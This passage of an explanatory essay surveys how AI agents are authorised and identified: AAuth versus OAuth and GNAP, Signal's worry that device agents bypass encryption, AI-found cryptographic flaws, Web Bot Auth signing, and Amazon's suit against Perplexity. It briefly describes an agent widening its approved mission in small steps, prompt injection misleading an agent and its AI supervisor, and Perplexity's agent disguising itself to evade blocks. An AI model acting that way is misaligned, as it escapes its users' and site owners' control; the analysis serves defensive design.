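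This is persuasive for an instruction like "find a hotel convenient for the conference". It is much weaker for a maximum price, which every airline already understands. The mission format allows additional structured fields, but the draft defines none for spending. Somebody therefore has to read two pieces of text to decide whether a mission permits a $640 charge, whereas a booking system using Rich Authorization Requests would reject the charge by comparing it with the limit.

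By default, the user makes this decision. The person server may instead delegate it to a "supervision server", which could be another AI agent applying an organisation's policy. Hardt expects supervision to shift from people to AI as AI improves. His protocol specifies what information the decision-maker receives, but not how to decide. An AI supervisor would read explanations written by the agent it supervises, so an attacker who had misled the agent could also try to mislead the supervisor. Hardt limits this risk by forbidding the person server to rely only on the agent's account when the service has described the same operation.

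He also warns that an agent could get approval for a modest mission and then broaden it in steps, each too small to refuse. He proposes showing the user all the accepted changes together whenever the agent asks for another.

Actions on the user's own device are harder to control. A mission can list approved tools, but the protocol doesn't stop the agent from using others, and the agent itself supplies the record of what it did. Hardt says the user's real leverage over such actions is her choice of agent provider.

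### Replies from OAuth and GNAP

The criticisms of identity and registration are largely out of date. A client ID metadata document already lets an agent use one web address as its identifier everywhere, without registration. Hardt's appendix argues only against the older Dynamic Client Registration. Hardt is still right that every running copy of an assistant shares that address, while AAuth gives each copy its own name and lets the provider cut off a compromised copy without disturbing the rest. SPIFFE names can do this too, though Hardt objects that SPIFFE works within one organisation's trust domain. AAuth makes it easier to look up an unfamiliar provider's keys, but the service still has to decide whether to trust that provider.

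DPoP addresses the criticism of bearer tokens, and Hardt himself recommends it for existing OAuth systems. He objects that an agent must first obtain a token for DPoP to protect, whereas an AAuth agent can identify itself on its first request to a service it has no prior relationship with. AAuth also requires proof of possession, but the IETF could require it in an OAuth profile for agents, so this difference supports stricter defaults more than a new protocol.

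DPoP and metadata documents don't answer the criticism that the service signs nothing. But under OAuth the airline usually runs both the booking system and the server that approves access, so it has little need to prove to itself what it asked for. The signature becomes necessary once a server that the airline doesn't control handles approval. The criticism therefore depends on Hardt's case for a person server.

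GNAP, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol, was an earlier attempt to start afresh and is a more awkward comparison for Hardt. Richer (2020), in *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol*, lists him as part of the five-member team that prepared its first working draft. The IETF published the finished protocol in October 2024. Hardt acknowledges that it already uses proof of possession by default, doesn't require clients to register, and allows approvals to arrive later.

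Hardt gives several reasons for not building on GNAP. Services in GNAP don't sign anything, and clients must deal directly with each service's authorization server. If one service needs another to complete a task, GNAP cannot carry the second service's request for consent back to the user. GNAP also offers so many options that two implementations could both follow it and still be unable to work together. A strict profile could fix this last problem, but Hardt thinks a profile covering all of his changes would in practice be a separate protocol.

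GNAP's history suggests that a better design is not enough to win adoption. The Model Context Protocol's designers chose OAuth even though GNAP was available and addressed several of the same objections. AAuth is at a much earlier stage. No IETF working group has adopted it, and Hardt describes all four known implementations as "exploratory". The text is still changing in important ways. Version 11 introduced person tokens and is inconsistent about whether a self-hosted agent may issue its own agent token.

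### A rival AAuth that keeps OAuth

Another proposal, also called *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), instead extends OAuth for customers who reach a company's support agent by phone or text message, where no browser can show an approval page. It grew out of an earlier draft by White (2025), also titled *AAuth*, in which the agent sends a reason with its request, much like the justification in Hardt's protocol.

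Companies have usually given support bots an account that can reach every customer's records. A model with that access could confuse two patients and send a prescription to the wrong one, or a caller could persuade it to move money out of a stranger's account. Rosenberg and White propose that the agent collect several of the caller's details, such as full name, date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. The authorization server issues a token, limited to that customer's records, only if all the details match. If the model changes a birth date from 3 April to 4 March, the details will almost certainly match no customer, and the server will refuse to issue a token.

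The reasoning accounts for a model's mistakes but not for an impostor who knows the right answers. In *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, Lombardo (2025) called the scheme "glorified Knowledge Based Authentication" and noted that personal details leak constantly. He pointed to an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets the server ask the customer to approve on her own phone. Aaron Parecki added in the same mailing-list thread that people should never give such details to another company's agent, and that OAuth was created to prevent this.

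An October 2025 revision of Rosenberg and White's draft kept the approach and still described the central exchange as "to be filled in". No working group had adopted the draft when it expired in April 2026. The problem they address is real, but keeping OAuth did not make their solution safe, because it brought back the practice of giving secrets to a program.

### What rests on the person server

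*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives Hardt's diagnosis some outside support. It reviews about 80 sources and rates ten standards, regulations and guidelines, though not AAuth. It rates OAuth "partial" because OAuth assumes that a person is available to consent and that only one program acts for her. It also cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Its claim that existing identity systems "have collapsed" is stronger than its own ratings support, since it rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production.

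The survey by Otsuka and colleagues is less encouraging about any new protocol. They argue that current mechanisms authenticate the "container", meaning the token or the running program, and cannot establish what the model inside will do next. They list verifying an agent's intent among five gaps that more engineering alone will not close. AAuth's signatures have the same limit. But AAuth also adds a server that has the user's instruction and can check requests against it, so the design's value depends heavily on that server.

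Hardt acknowledges that someone who stole a person server's signing key could forge identity claims at every service that accepts that server. In the three-party mode, the person server also issues the tokens that grant access, so the thief could approve his own requests in its users' names. A signing key stolen from the airline's OAuth server would expose only accounts at the airline.

In the three- and four-party modes, the person server also sees every authorization request her agents make, including the service, the scope and the mission. Those requests could involve her bank, her doctor and her employer as well as the airline. The pseudonyms make it harder for those services to combine their records about her, though Hardt acknowledges that they could still link her visits by the agent's key, which is the same at every service.

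His main safeguard is that the user chooses her person server, may run a small one herself, and can move to another at any time. But services recognise her by the combination of server and pseudonym, and the draft forbids them to match a pseudonym from one server with a record created under another. After a move, no service would recognise her until she linked her accounts again. She could avoid this by keeping the person server at a web address she owns, which few people are likely to do.

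The person server may not be independent of the agent, either. Hardt separates it from the agent provider partly so that the provider does not learn which services the woman uses, but he lets one operator fill both roles. If the agent's maker also supplied the person server, she would be relying on that company to judge whether its own agent was following her instructions.

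## The view that an agent on the device undoes end-to-end encryption

OAuth and AAuth limit what an agent can do at a service such as the airline, but not what it can read on the user's phone. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has made this her main objection to agents. She argues that an agent with access to the whole device makes end-to-end encryption irrelevant.

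Suppose the woman flying to Denver is staying with a friend there, and they arranged the visit over Signal. He has sent her his address, his front door code, and the news that he is about to leave his job, which he has told nobody else.

### From key agreement to readable text

When the friend installed Signal, his phone generated several key pairs, kept the secret keys and uploaded the public ones to Signal's server. To start the chat, the woman's phone downloaded his public keys, combined them with its own secret keys to compute a shared secret, and sent its public keys with the first message. His phone could then compute the same secret, as in TLS, but Signal's server could not because it had only the public keys.

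The phones start from that secret and derive a new key for every message, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and they delete each key after use. An attacker who copies the current keys from a phone therefore can't decrypt older messages that he recorded from the network. The phones also keep exchanging fresh public keys as the two people reply to each other, so the stolen keys soon stop working for new messages too. The sender's phone encrypts each message, and the recipient's phone checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and displays it.

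A dishonest server could still hand out a false public key and read the messages it relays. Signal lets two people detect this by comparing a "safety number" calculated from their keys, but the check protects them only if they do it.

A message is readable on the sender's phone while the sender types it and on the recipient's phone after decryption. It is also readable wherever either phone puts an unencrypted copy, such as in a notification, a screenshot or a backup. If the recipient has linked a laptop to the account, the laptop has its own keys and is an endpoint too.

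The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (January 2025) that, with this encryption, only the participants' devices can read a message in transit, along with anyone the participants or their devices choose to share it with, an exception he calls "the Big Asterisk". The encryption has no effect on what happens to the message after delivery.

### Whittaker's argument

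Signal relies on the operating system to draw its window and pass on what the user types. The operating system has therefore always been able to read the user's messages, and Signal's privacy depends on it not doing so. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Whittaker and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari argued that agents end the operating system's neutrality. An operating system with a built-in agent observes and records what the user does in every application, and the operating system's maker decides how. If it can capture a message before encryption or after decryption, the design of the messaging app no longer matters.

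Whittaker repeated the argument at Davos in January 2026. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that she called the change "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system. In June she applied the argument to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that the company's Copilot assistant could do a user's Christmas shopping by following family group chats. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said Copilot would need her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to message her siblings as her. She said this would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

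The danger comes partly from giving one agent so much access. An attacker who takes over this agent gets the user's messages, card and calendar together, whereas taking over a shopping app yields only a shopping account. Whittaker expects the first such attack to use prompt injection. An app's developers can do little about it, because the agent has permissions that their app did not grant. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that an agent's access to Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being".

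The clearest incident so far involved Clawdbot, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging accounts. CyberInsider reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of Clawdbot control panels open to the public internet, some with no login. The panels exposed conversation histories, API keys and OAuth tokens. One common mistake was to trust any connection from the same machine. When the operator put a proxy in front of the panel, every visitor's connection appeared to come from that machine, so the panel let everyone in.

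One operator had left Signal's device-linking credentials in a public panel. Anyone who found the panel could link a new device to the account and read its messages. Signal's cryptography worked correctly, encrypting messages to the intruder's device as if it were another of the owner's. This supports Whittaker's point about concentrated access. It is weaker evidence about agents built into operating systems, because volunteers had installed and misconfigured this one, and Microsoft or Apple are unlikely to leave a control panel open to the internet.

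Her word "backdoor" is questionable. It usually means access built for a third party without the user's knowledge, but the woman would have switched on her agent herself. The word better fits the position of the woman's friend, whose messages become readable to a company he did not choose and may not know about.

The argument also has a history that predates agents. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), Whittaker argued that the campaign to legalise strong encryption, which succeeded in the United States in 1999, had not secured privacy. Companies could still decide where to use encryption and for whose benefit, and they protected card payments with it long before they protected people's conversations. She now fears that companies will make a similar choice about agents.

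### What leaves the phone

The woman asks her agent to summarise the chat and put the arrangements in her calendar. If the agent uses a remote model, the friend's messages travel as follows.

1. Signal decrypts them on her phone, as it always does.
2. The agent collects the text. It might use an image of the screen, her notifications, or the interface that lets screen readers speak the contents of a window.
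3. The agent's program adds the messages to her instruction and sends everything to the model's operator over TLS.
4. The operator's server decrypts the text, because the model needs it in readable form.
5. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as the calendar, its loop sends the whole text to the server again. Unless the developer has arranged to trim it, that includes the friend's messages, even when the next step has nothing to do with him.

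The model's operator receives messages that Signal cannot read, even though every connection on this route is encrypted. The operator's own policy determines how long it keeps them. Fully homomorphic encryption would in principle let the server compute on text it cannot read, but Green thinks this will be impractical for a long time for anything larger than the tiny models a phone could run by itself.

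Green gives the example of a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads the messages he receives, though the other members never agreed to it. WhatsApp has delivered the messages securely, so its technical guarantee holds. But the other members probably took the encryption notice at the top of the chat as a promise about where their words would go. Green doesn't expect the law to help much, since companies can bury the necessary consent in their terms of service.

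Nolan reported that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, says its AI features run only when a user chooses to use them and that its assistant cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. This restriction rules out the kind of constant listening that Suleyman described. However, any member of a group chat can send its messages to the assistant without the others' consent.

People could already take screenshots or repeat what a friend told them. The woman could have shown the chat to her sister, but she would have chosen which messages to show, and she would probably have left out the part about his job. An agent with standing access copies the whole conversation without anyone deciding whether any of it should be passed on.

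### Microsoft's Recall

Recall, a feature of some Windows computers, can take a message out of Signal's control without sending it off the machine. According to Voss's series of blog posts on unrequested features, Recall continuously takes snapshots of the screen, indexes them with an AI model on the computer, and lets the user search her past activity in ordinary language.

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. Security researchers who examined early copies found that it stored text extracted from the screen in an unencrypted database. Any malicious program running under the user's account could have copied months of activity, including decrypted messages. Microsoft postponed the release and rebuilt the feature. The redesigned Recall is off until the user turns it on. It encrypts the snapshots and the index with keys protected by the computer's security chip, processes them in an isolated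 area of memory, and requires the user's face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them. Microsoft released this version for its Copilot+ computers in April 2025. Tiwari and Whittaker credit the change to "technically-grounded collective outrage".

The redesign makes the archive much harder to steal, but the archive still exists. If the friend sets his message to disappear after a day, Signal will delete it from the woman's laptop, but a snapshot Recall took before then can remain. He has no way of knowing whether she uses Recall.

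Signal responded in May 2025 by marking its Windows app's window as copyright-protected, as a film service does to prevent copying. Windows then leaves the window blank in screenshots, including those that Recall takes. Users also cannot take screenshots of it themselves unless they turn the protection off, and the protection can interfere with screen readers that blind people use. Tiwari and Whittaker call such workarounds unsustainable.

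Recall is weaker evidence about agents than Whittaker's use of it suggests, because it records and searches but doesn't carry out tasks, and its snapshots stay on the computer. It does show that a major operating-system maker was willing to collect the contents of every app by default, and that public criticism could make the company change its plans.

### Keeping the model on the device or in a sealed server

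One reply to Whittaker is to run the model on the phone, so that step 3 never happens. This protects the friend's messages from the model's operator. Green doubts that this is practical, because even the best iPhones typically wait until they are charging at night to analyse photos, and many people own phones that cost a fraction as much. The most capable models still run in data centres, so an agent that has to plan a trip well will usually have reason to send the text there. Local processing also doesn't prevent a device from keeping an archive like Recall's, or stop an agent from reading a message locally and then repeating it in an email.

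Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to give users the power of a remote model without giving the model's operator their text. It relies on attestation, in which a server proves what software it is running.

1. Each server is a locked-down machine of Apple's own design that will start only software Apple has approved.
2. The server signs a statement containing a hash of that software, and Apple lists the hashes of all its approved versions in a public log that it cannot quietly alter.
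3. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed version can read it.
4. A different server, chosen at random, handles each request and keeps nothing afterwards.

Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can look for flaws, but it does not publish all of the source code. Green calls the result "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" because it depends on a lot of complicated hardware and software working correctly. He still considers it much better than sending the text to ordinary servers that employees can presumably log in to.

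He hoped in January 2025 that other companies would copy the idea, and some have. WhatsApp announced Private Processing that April for features such as summarising unread messages. It runs the model in a part of the server that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, and it routes requests through another company's relay so that Meta cannot easily tell who sent them. Google followed in November with Private AI Compute.

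These systems suit summaries better than agents. The server returns a summary to the phone and keeps no copy, but an agent has to send information to fare sites, calendars and perhaps other agents. Attestation shows that a server is running the published program, but the model can still follow a planted instruction and enter the friend's address in a web form.

Green also objects that a capable agent on the phone may not work only for its owner. When he wrote, the UK and the EU had been debating laws that would require automated scanning of private messages. One obstacle was that companies had not built software able to understand private conversations, and had resisted doing so. A general-purpose agent removes that obstacle, and a government could then demand that the agent report, for instance, whether its owner was cheating on her taxes. The objection applies whether the model runs locally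 or on a sealed server.

This is a political prediction, and not all events have supported it. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 the European Parliament let expire a temporary rule that had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily for child abuse material. But Green's technical point holds, because a phone that can answer any question about its owner's messages can also answer questions from the police.

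### Letting an app refuse

Tiwari and Whittaker propose that operating systems give developers an official way to mark an app as sensitive. By default, no agent would have access to such an app, whether the agent came with the operating system or with another program such as a browser. The user could then grant or deny access app by app. They also want companies to explain plainly what their agents read, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

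The default matters most to the friend. He cannot change the settings on the woman's phone, but if every phone blocked agents from Signal by default, her agent could not read his messages unless she chose to allow it. An app-by-app permission without that default would protect him less, because people tend to grant the permissions an assistant requests during setup.

The proposal would still require trust in the company that enforces the restriction, which would often be the one selling the agent. The woman could also override the restriction or paste the chat into an assistant. Forbidding this would be hard to defend, especially if she is blind and uses an agent to read her messages aloud. So the restriction can prevent routine collection, which is Whittaker's main complaint, but it cannot let the friend stop the woman from sharing their chat with an agent.

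### Whether the encryption itself is still sound

Whittaker's argument assumes that the cryptography is sound. At Davos she could say that it was, and that the trouble lay in what surrounded it, but by December 2026 that was no longer quite so clear. It helps to separate the mathematics of an encryption method, the software that implements it, and the endpoint. Programmers can usually correct a mistake in the software with an update. If the mathematics is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years. An agent that reads messages at the endpoint with its user's permission involves neither kind of fault.

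AI has found faults in encryption software. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the startup AISLE found all twelve of the vulnerabilities fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that protects a large share of internet traffic. Some were in code from 1998. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major encryption libraries. These were programmers' errors in using the algorithms and did not show weaknesses in the algorithms.

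The same Anthropic paper, from July, describes two attacks on the mathematics. The more important one concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a defense against future quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who found it. Mythos found one after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

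Anthropic summarised this as halving the key strength. The effect on the larger versions is less certain. The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128, and speculatively as few as 81. No deployed system used HAWK, and nobody could carry out even the easiest of those attacks in practice, but the finding still ended HAWK's candidacy. Birch reports that its designers withdrew it.

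The other attack concerns AES, the cipher that encrypts most internet traffic once two parties have agreed on a key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. It found a way to avoid one of the guesses in the best existing attack, making that attack 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would first have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen texts, which is about 4 followed by 31 zeros. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher. Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that Mythos found nothing stronger.

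Later results were similar. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions, including a voting protocol. In each case the fault was in the construction, not in the underlying hard problem. In September, AI coding agents helped set two records for factoring the large numbers that RSA encryption depends on. The larger number had 896 bits, while real systems use 2,048. According to Birch, the agents made an existing method run faster and added no new mathematics. In October he wrote that nothing in widespread use had been broken.

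That needed qualifying six weeks later. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithm, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

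The US government had been less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA) found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat".

The New York Times then reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, which phones and websites widely use to agree on keys and sign data. According to Slashdot's summary of the story, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), some of the newspaper's unnamed sources said an attack would not need a quantum computer. One source thought only a weaker version was affected, and the newspaper could not establish how serious the flaw was. The companies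 have confirmed none of these details. So AI has found a mathematical weakness in cryptography that people use now, but there is no public evidence that anyone can use it to read a protected message.

Anthropic's papers on lattices, which appeared at about the same time, address a separate issue. They describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The mathematics appears weaker than expected, but not weak enough to abandon. The NSA has announced no plan to stop using ML-KEM.

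The trouble appears in key agreement rather than in AES, which fits an explanation Green gave in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (July 2026). Designers can make a cipher like AES as messy as they like, but public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the secret key. People have found only a handful of these structures. An AI that searches thoroughly is more likely to find a second shortcut in a neat structure than in a messy one.

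Signal would be less exposed than many services if the report about elliptic curves proved serious. Since 2023, its key agreement has combined an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method from the ML-KEM family, so someone who recorded a newer chat off the network would have to break both to read it. Only the curve protects older recordings, and Signal still relies on the curve alone to verify who is at the other end.

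Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and they support the government's call for others to hurry too. This would protect the friend's messages from someone recording the network, but it would not stop the remote model's server from reading the copy that the woman's agent sent, because that server receives the key and is allowed to use it.

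## Whether an agent must identify itself to the websites it visits

If the woman's agent uses her cookie to book her flight through the airline's ordinary website, the airline may be unable to tell the agent from her. People disagree about whether the airline is entitled to know, and in the United States the question has reached a federal appeals court.

### Two views of a visiting agent

On one view, the agent is another feature of the user's browser. People already visit websites with screen readers, translators and ad blockers without asking each site for permission. Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the 2003 threat model, defends this position in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. He argues that if a shop may dictate terms to agents and hold their makers responsible, a news site could equally forbid ad blockers and sue the maker of any browser that includes one.

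On the other view, a website must recognise agents before it can set terms for them, limit how much of its capacity they use, or turn them away. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) add that regulations may require automated systems to be open about what they are, and that agents need protection from impostors. The load on a site can be a problem because an agent could open hundreds of pages in the time a person takes to compare five flights.

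The practical disagreement is over whether the visitor must help the site recognise it. Sites have tried for decades to manage without that help.

### Why the older signals fail

A browser normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser, with each request, but any program can send any string. Browsers have long copied one another's strings because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built on Chrome's code, often send Chrome's string. Meunier and Major point out that even an honest agent may need both to look like Chrome, so that pages display properly, and to tell the site that it is an agent.

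IP addresses, the numerical addresses from which requests arrive, are harder to fake. A large operator can publish a list of the addresses its agents use. But a small operator typically rents machines from a cloud company, whose addresses pass from customer to customer. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may carry a bad reputation from a previous owner. Checking addresses also can't distinguish the woman from an agent inside her own browser, because both connect from the same address.

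The third signal is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. It began as an informal convention in 1994, and the IETF made it a standard in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, and the standard states that the file does not control access. It was written for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and operators disagree about whether it applies to an agent that fetches one page because a user asked about it.

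That disagreement became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare's engineers registered new domains that no search engine listed and barred all automated visitors from them. Perplexity's service still answered questions about these sites with details from their pages. The engineers reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared name, requests continued under an ordinary Chrome string from addresses that Perplexity had not published. They counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the declared name. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

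Perplexity replied that its software fetches a page only when it needs it to answer a user's question, so it acts as the user's agent, not as a crawler. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument about volume, because nothing in those requests ties them to an operator. The test with new domains is better evidence, and the reply about BrowserBase's traffic does not explain it. But Cloudflare's engineers were the users who asked for those pages, so the test shows that Perplexity fetched pages against the site owner's wishes when a user asked, which Perplexity considers legitimate, and not that it was collecting pages in bulk.

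### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, is developing a signal that is harder for an impostor to copy. On 1 September 2026, the group published its first version of a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for signing chosen parts of a web request, which AAuth also uses.

1. The agent's operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed address on its own domain.
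2. Before it sends a request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. These must include either the website's name or the full address of the page. The agent also states when it made the signature, when the signature expires and which key it used, and adds the label "web-bot-auth".
3. The agent writes these items out in a fixed order and signs the resulting text with its secret key.
4. It adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a request. "Signature-Input" lists what the agent signed, "Signature" contains the signature, and "Signature-Agent" tells the site where to find the key directory.
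5. The airline's server fetches the directory over HTTPS, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and finds the matching key.
6. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.

The airline doesn't need an earlier relationship with the operator, but it must look up the key and the directory's address together. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on his own domain, wait for the airline to save it, and then sign a request that names somebody else's domain. The airline would find a valid key and attribute the request to the wrong operator.

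Suppose the agent has misread a page and is about to buy the $640 ticket. Its request might look like this, with the long values shortened and with explanatory notes on the lines that begin with "#":

```
# The action, and the site it is meant for
POST /book HTTP/1.1
Host: www.airline.example
# Chrome's string, so that pages display properly
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
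# Identifies the woman's account
Cookie: session=8f2c...
# A hash of the order at the bottom
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mEkX...:
# Where to find the operator's public keys
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
# What the agent signed, for how long (60 seconds), with which key
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796137200;
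  expires=1796137260;keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
# The signature itself
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:

flight=DEN-0312&fare=640
```

This agent signs more than the draft requires. A signature that covers only the website's name and the "Signature-Agent" line would satisfy the draft, which recommends but does not require that it expire within 24 hours. Anyone who copied such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same airline, with any contents, until it expired. Meunier and Major do not require agents to sign the contents because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no contents. That is sensible for a crawler, but an airline selling tickets should insist on a signature that covers the order, as this one does.

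### What a valid signature proves

The signature proves that someone with a key published by assistant.example signed those parts of the request. The directory's address is reserved for the domain's owner, so the airline can attribute the key to that owner and identify the operator by its domain. As with a website's certificate, this doesn't show whether the owner is honest. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its domain and return under a new one. Meunier and Major say they are designing for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

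The signature contains no information about the user or her $400 limit, because the draft leaves user identity and delegation of authority to other standards. The site still has to assume that the software is doing what its user wants.

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a program.

Signing requests is easier for an agent that runs in its operator's data centre, where the operator can keep its secret key safe, than for one that runs in a browser on the user's laptop. A key shared by every copy of the browser would soon leak, and a separate key for each copy could identify the user. The operator's server could sign each request for the browser, but the operator would then have to see what it was signing.

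### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court filing for the EFF, Mozilla and others, divides Comet into three parts: an ordinary browser that exchanges messages with the website, an assistant inside it that reads the displayed page and operates the controls, and Perplexity's servers, which run the AI model. The appeals court, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), similarly said that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site.

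In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity placed orders for customers through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and agreed to stop when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, shopping in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as Amazon's terms require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

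Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against breaking into computers, and its California counterpart. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argues that it has a right to know and control who enters its private servers. It says that criminals can hijack Comet's assistant through prompt injection, which puts customers' data at risk. It also accuses Comet of degrading the shopping experience. Kaba's example was that Comet doesn't give customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

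Perplexity argued that an agent shopping for a user acts no differently from a person with a browser. Its supporters added that the user's password stays on her device, that only her computer contacts Amazon, and that anyone can view most Amazon pages without logging in. Law360 reported that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition with its own AI tools and to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements.

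Amazon's security argument deserves more weight than its argument about the shopping experience. A customer who installs Comet has chosen it over Amazon's own pages, and an agent that ignores sponsored products may serve her better. Prompt injection is a real danger, since an attacker could hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon's site. But Rescorla points out that ordinary browsers also have serious flaws, and he doubts that prompt injection alone explains why Amazon sued.

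On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction against Perplexity. She found that a user's permission did not amount to permission from Amazon (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended her order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer pointed out that if someone cuts Comet's connection to Perplexity, the shopping stops, so the user cannot be the only one accessing the store. Rescorla answers that the agent could work without the connection if Perplexity put a smaller model on the user's computer. But he also gives an example that counts against Perplexity, in which a company sends a browser instructions unrelated to the user's wishes and the resulting requests still come from her machine. The origin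 of a request therefore doesn't show who is directing it.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity because it found that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in computer-crime law, on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and added in a footnote that Amazon may still set terms of service for its users.

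Agents therefore have no general right to shop without identifying themselves. Amazon can still require them to do so in its terms, and the ruling may have shifted the legal risk onto the customer. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. If the airline had similar terms, the woman might be breaking them because of how someone else designed her browser.

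Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case then continued in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now says server evidence contradicts a statement Perplexity made to the Ninth Circuit. If that evidence showed Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon directly, it would undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

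### The worry about gatekeepers

A site that can recognise agents reliably can also refuse them selectively. McSherry and colleagues warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses their websites. With signed requests, a site could exercise a similar veto without going to court. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rivals out because it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. In September it also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

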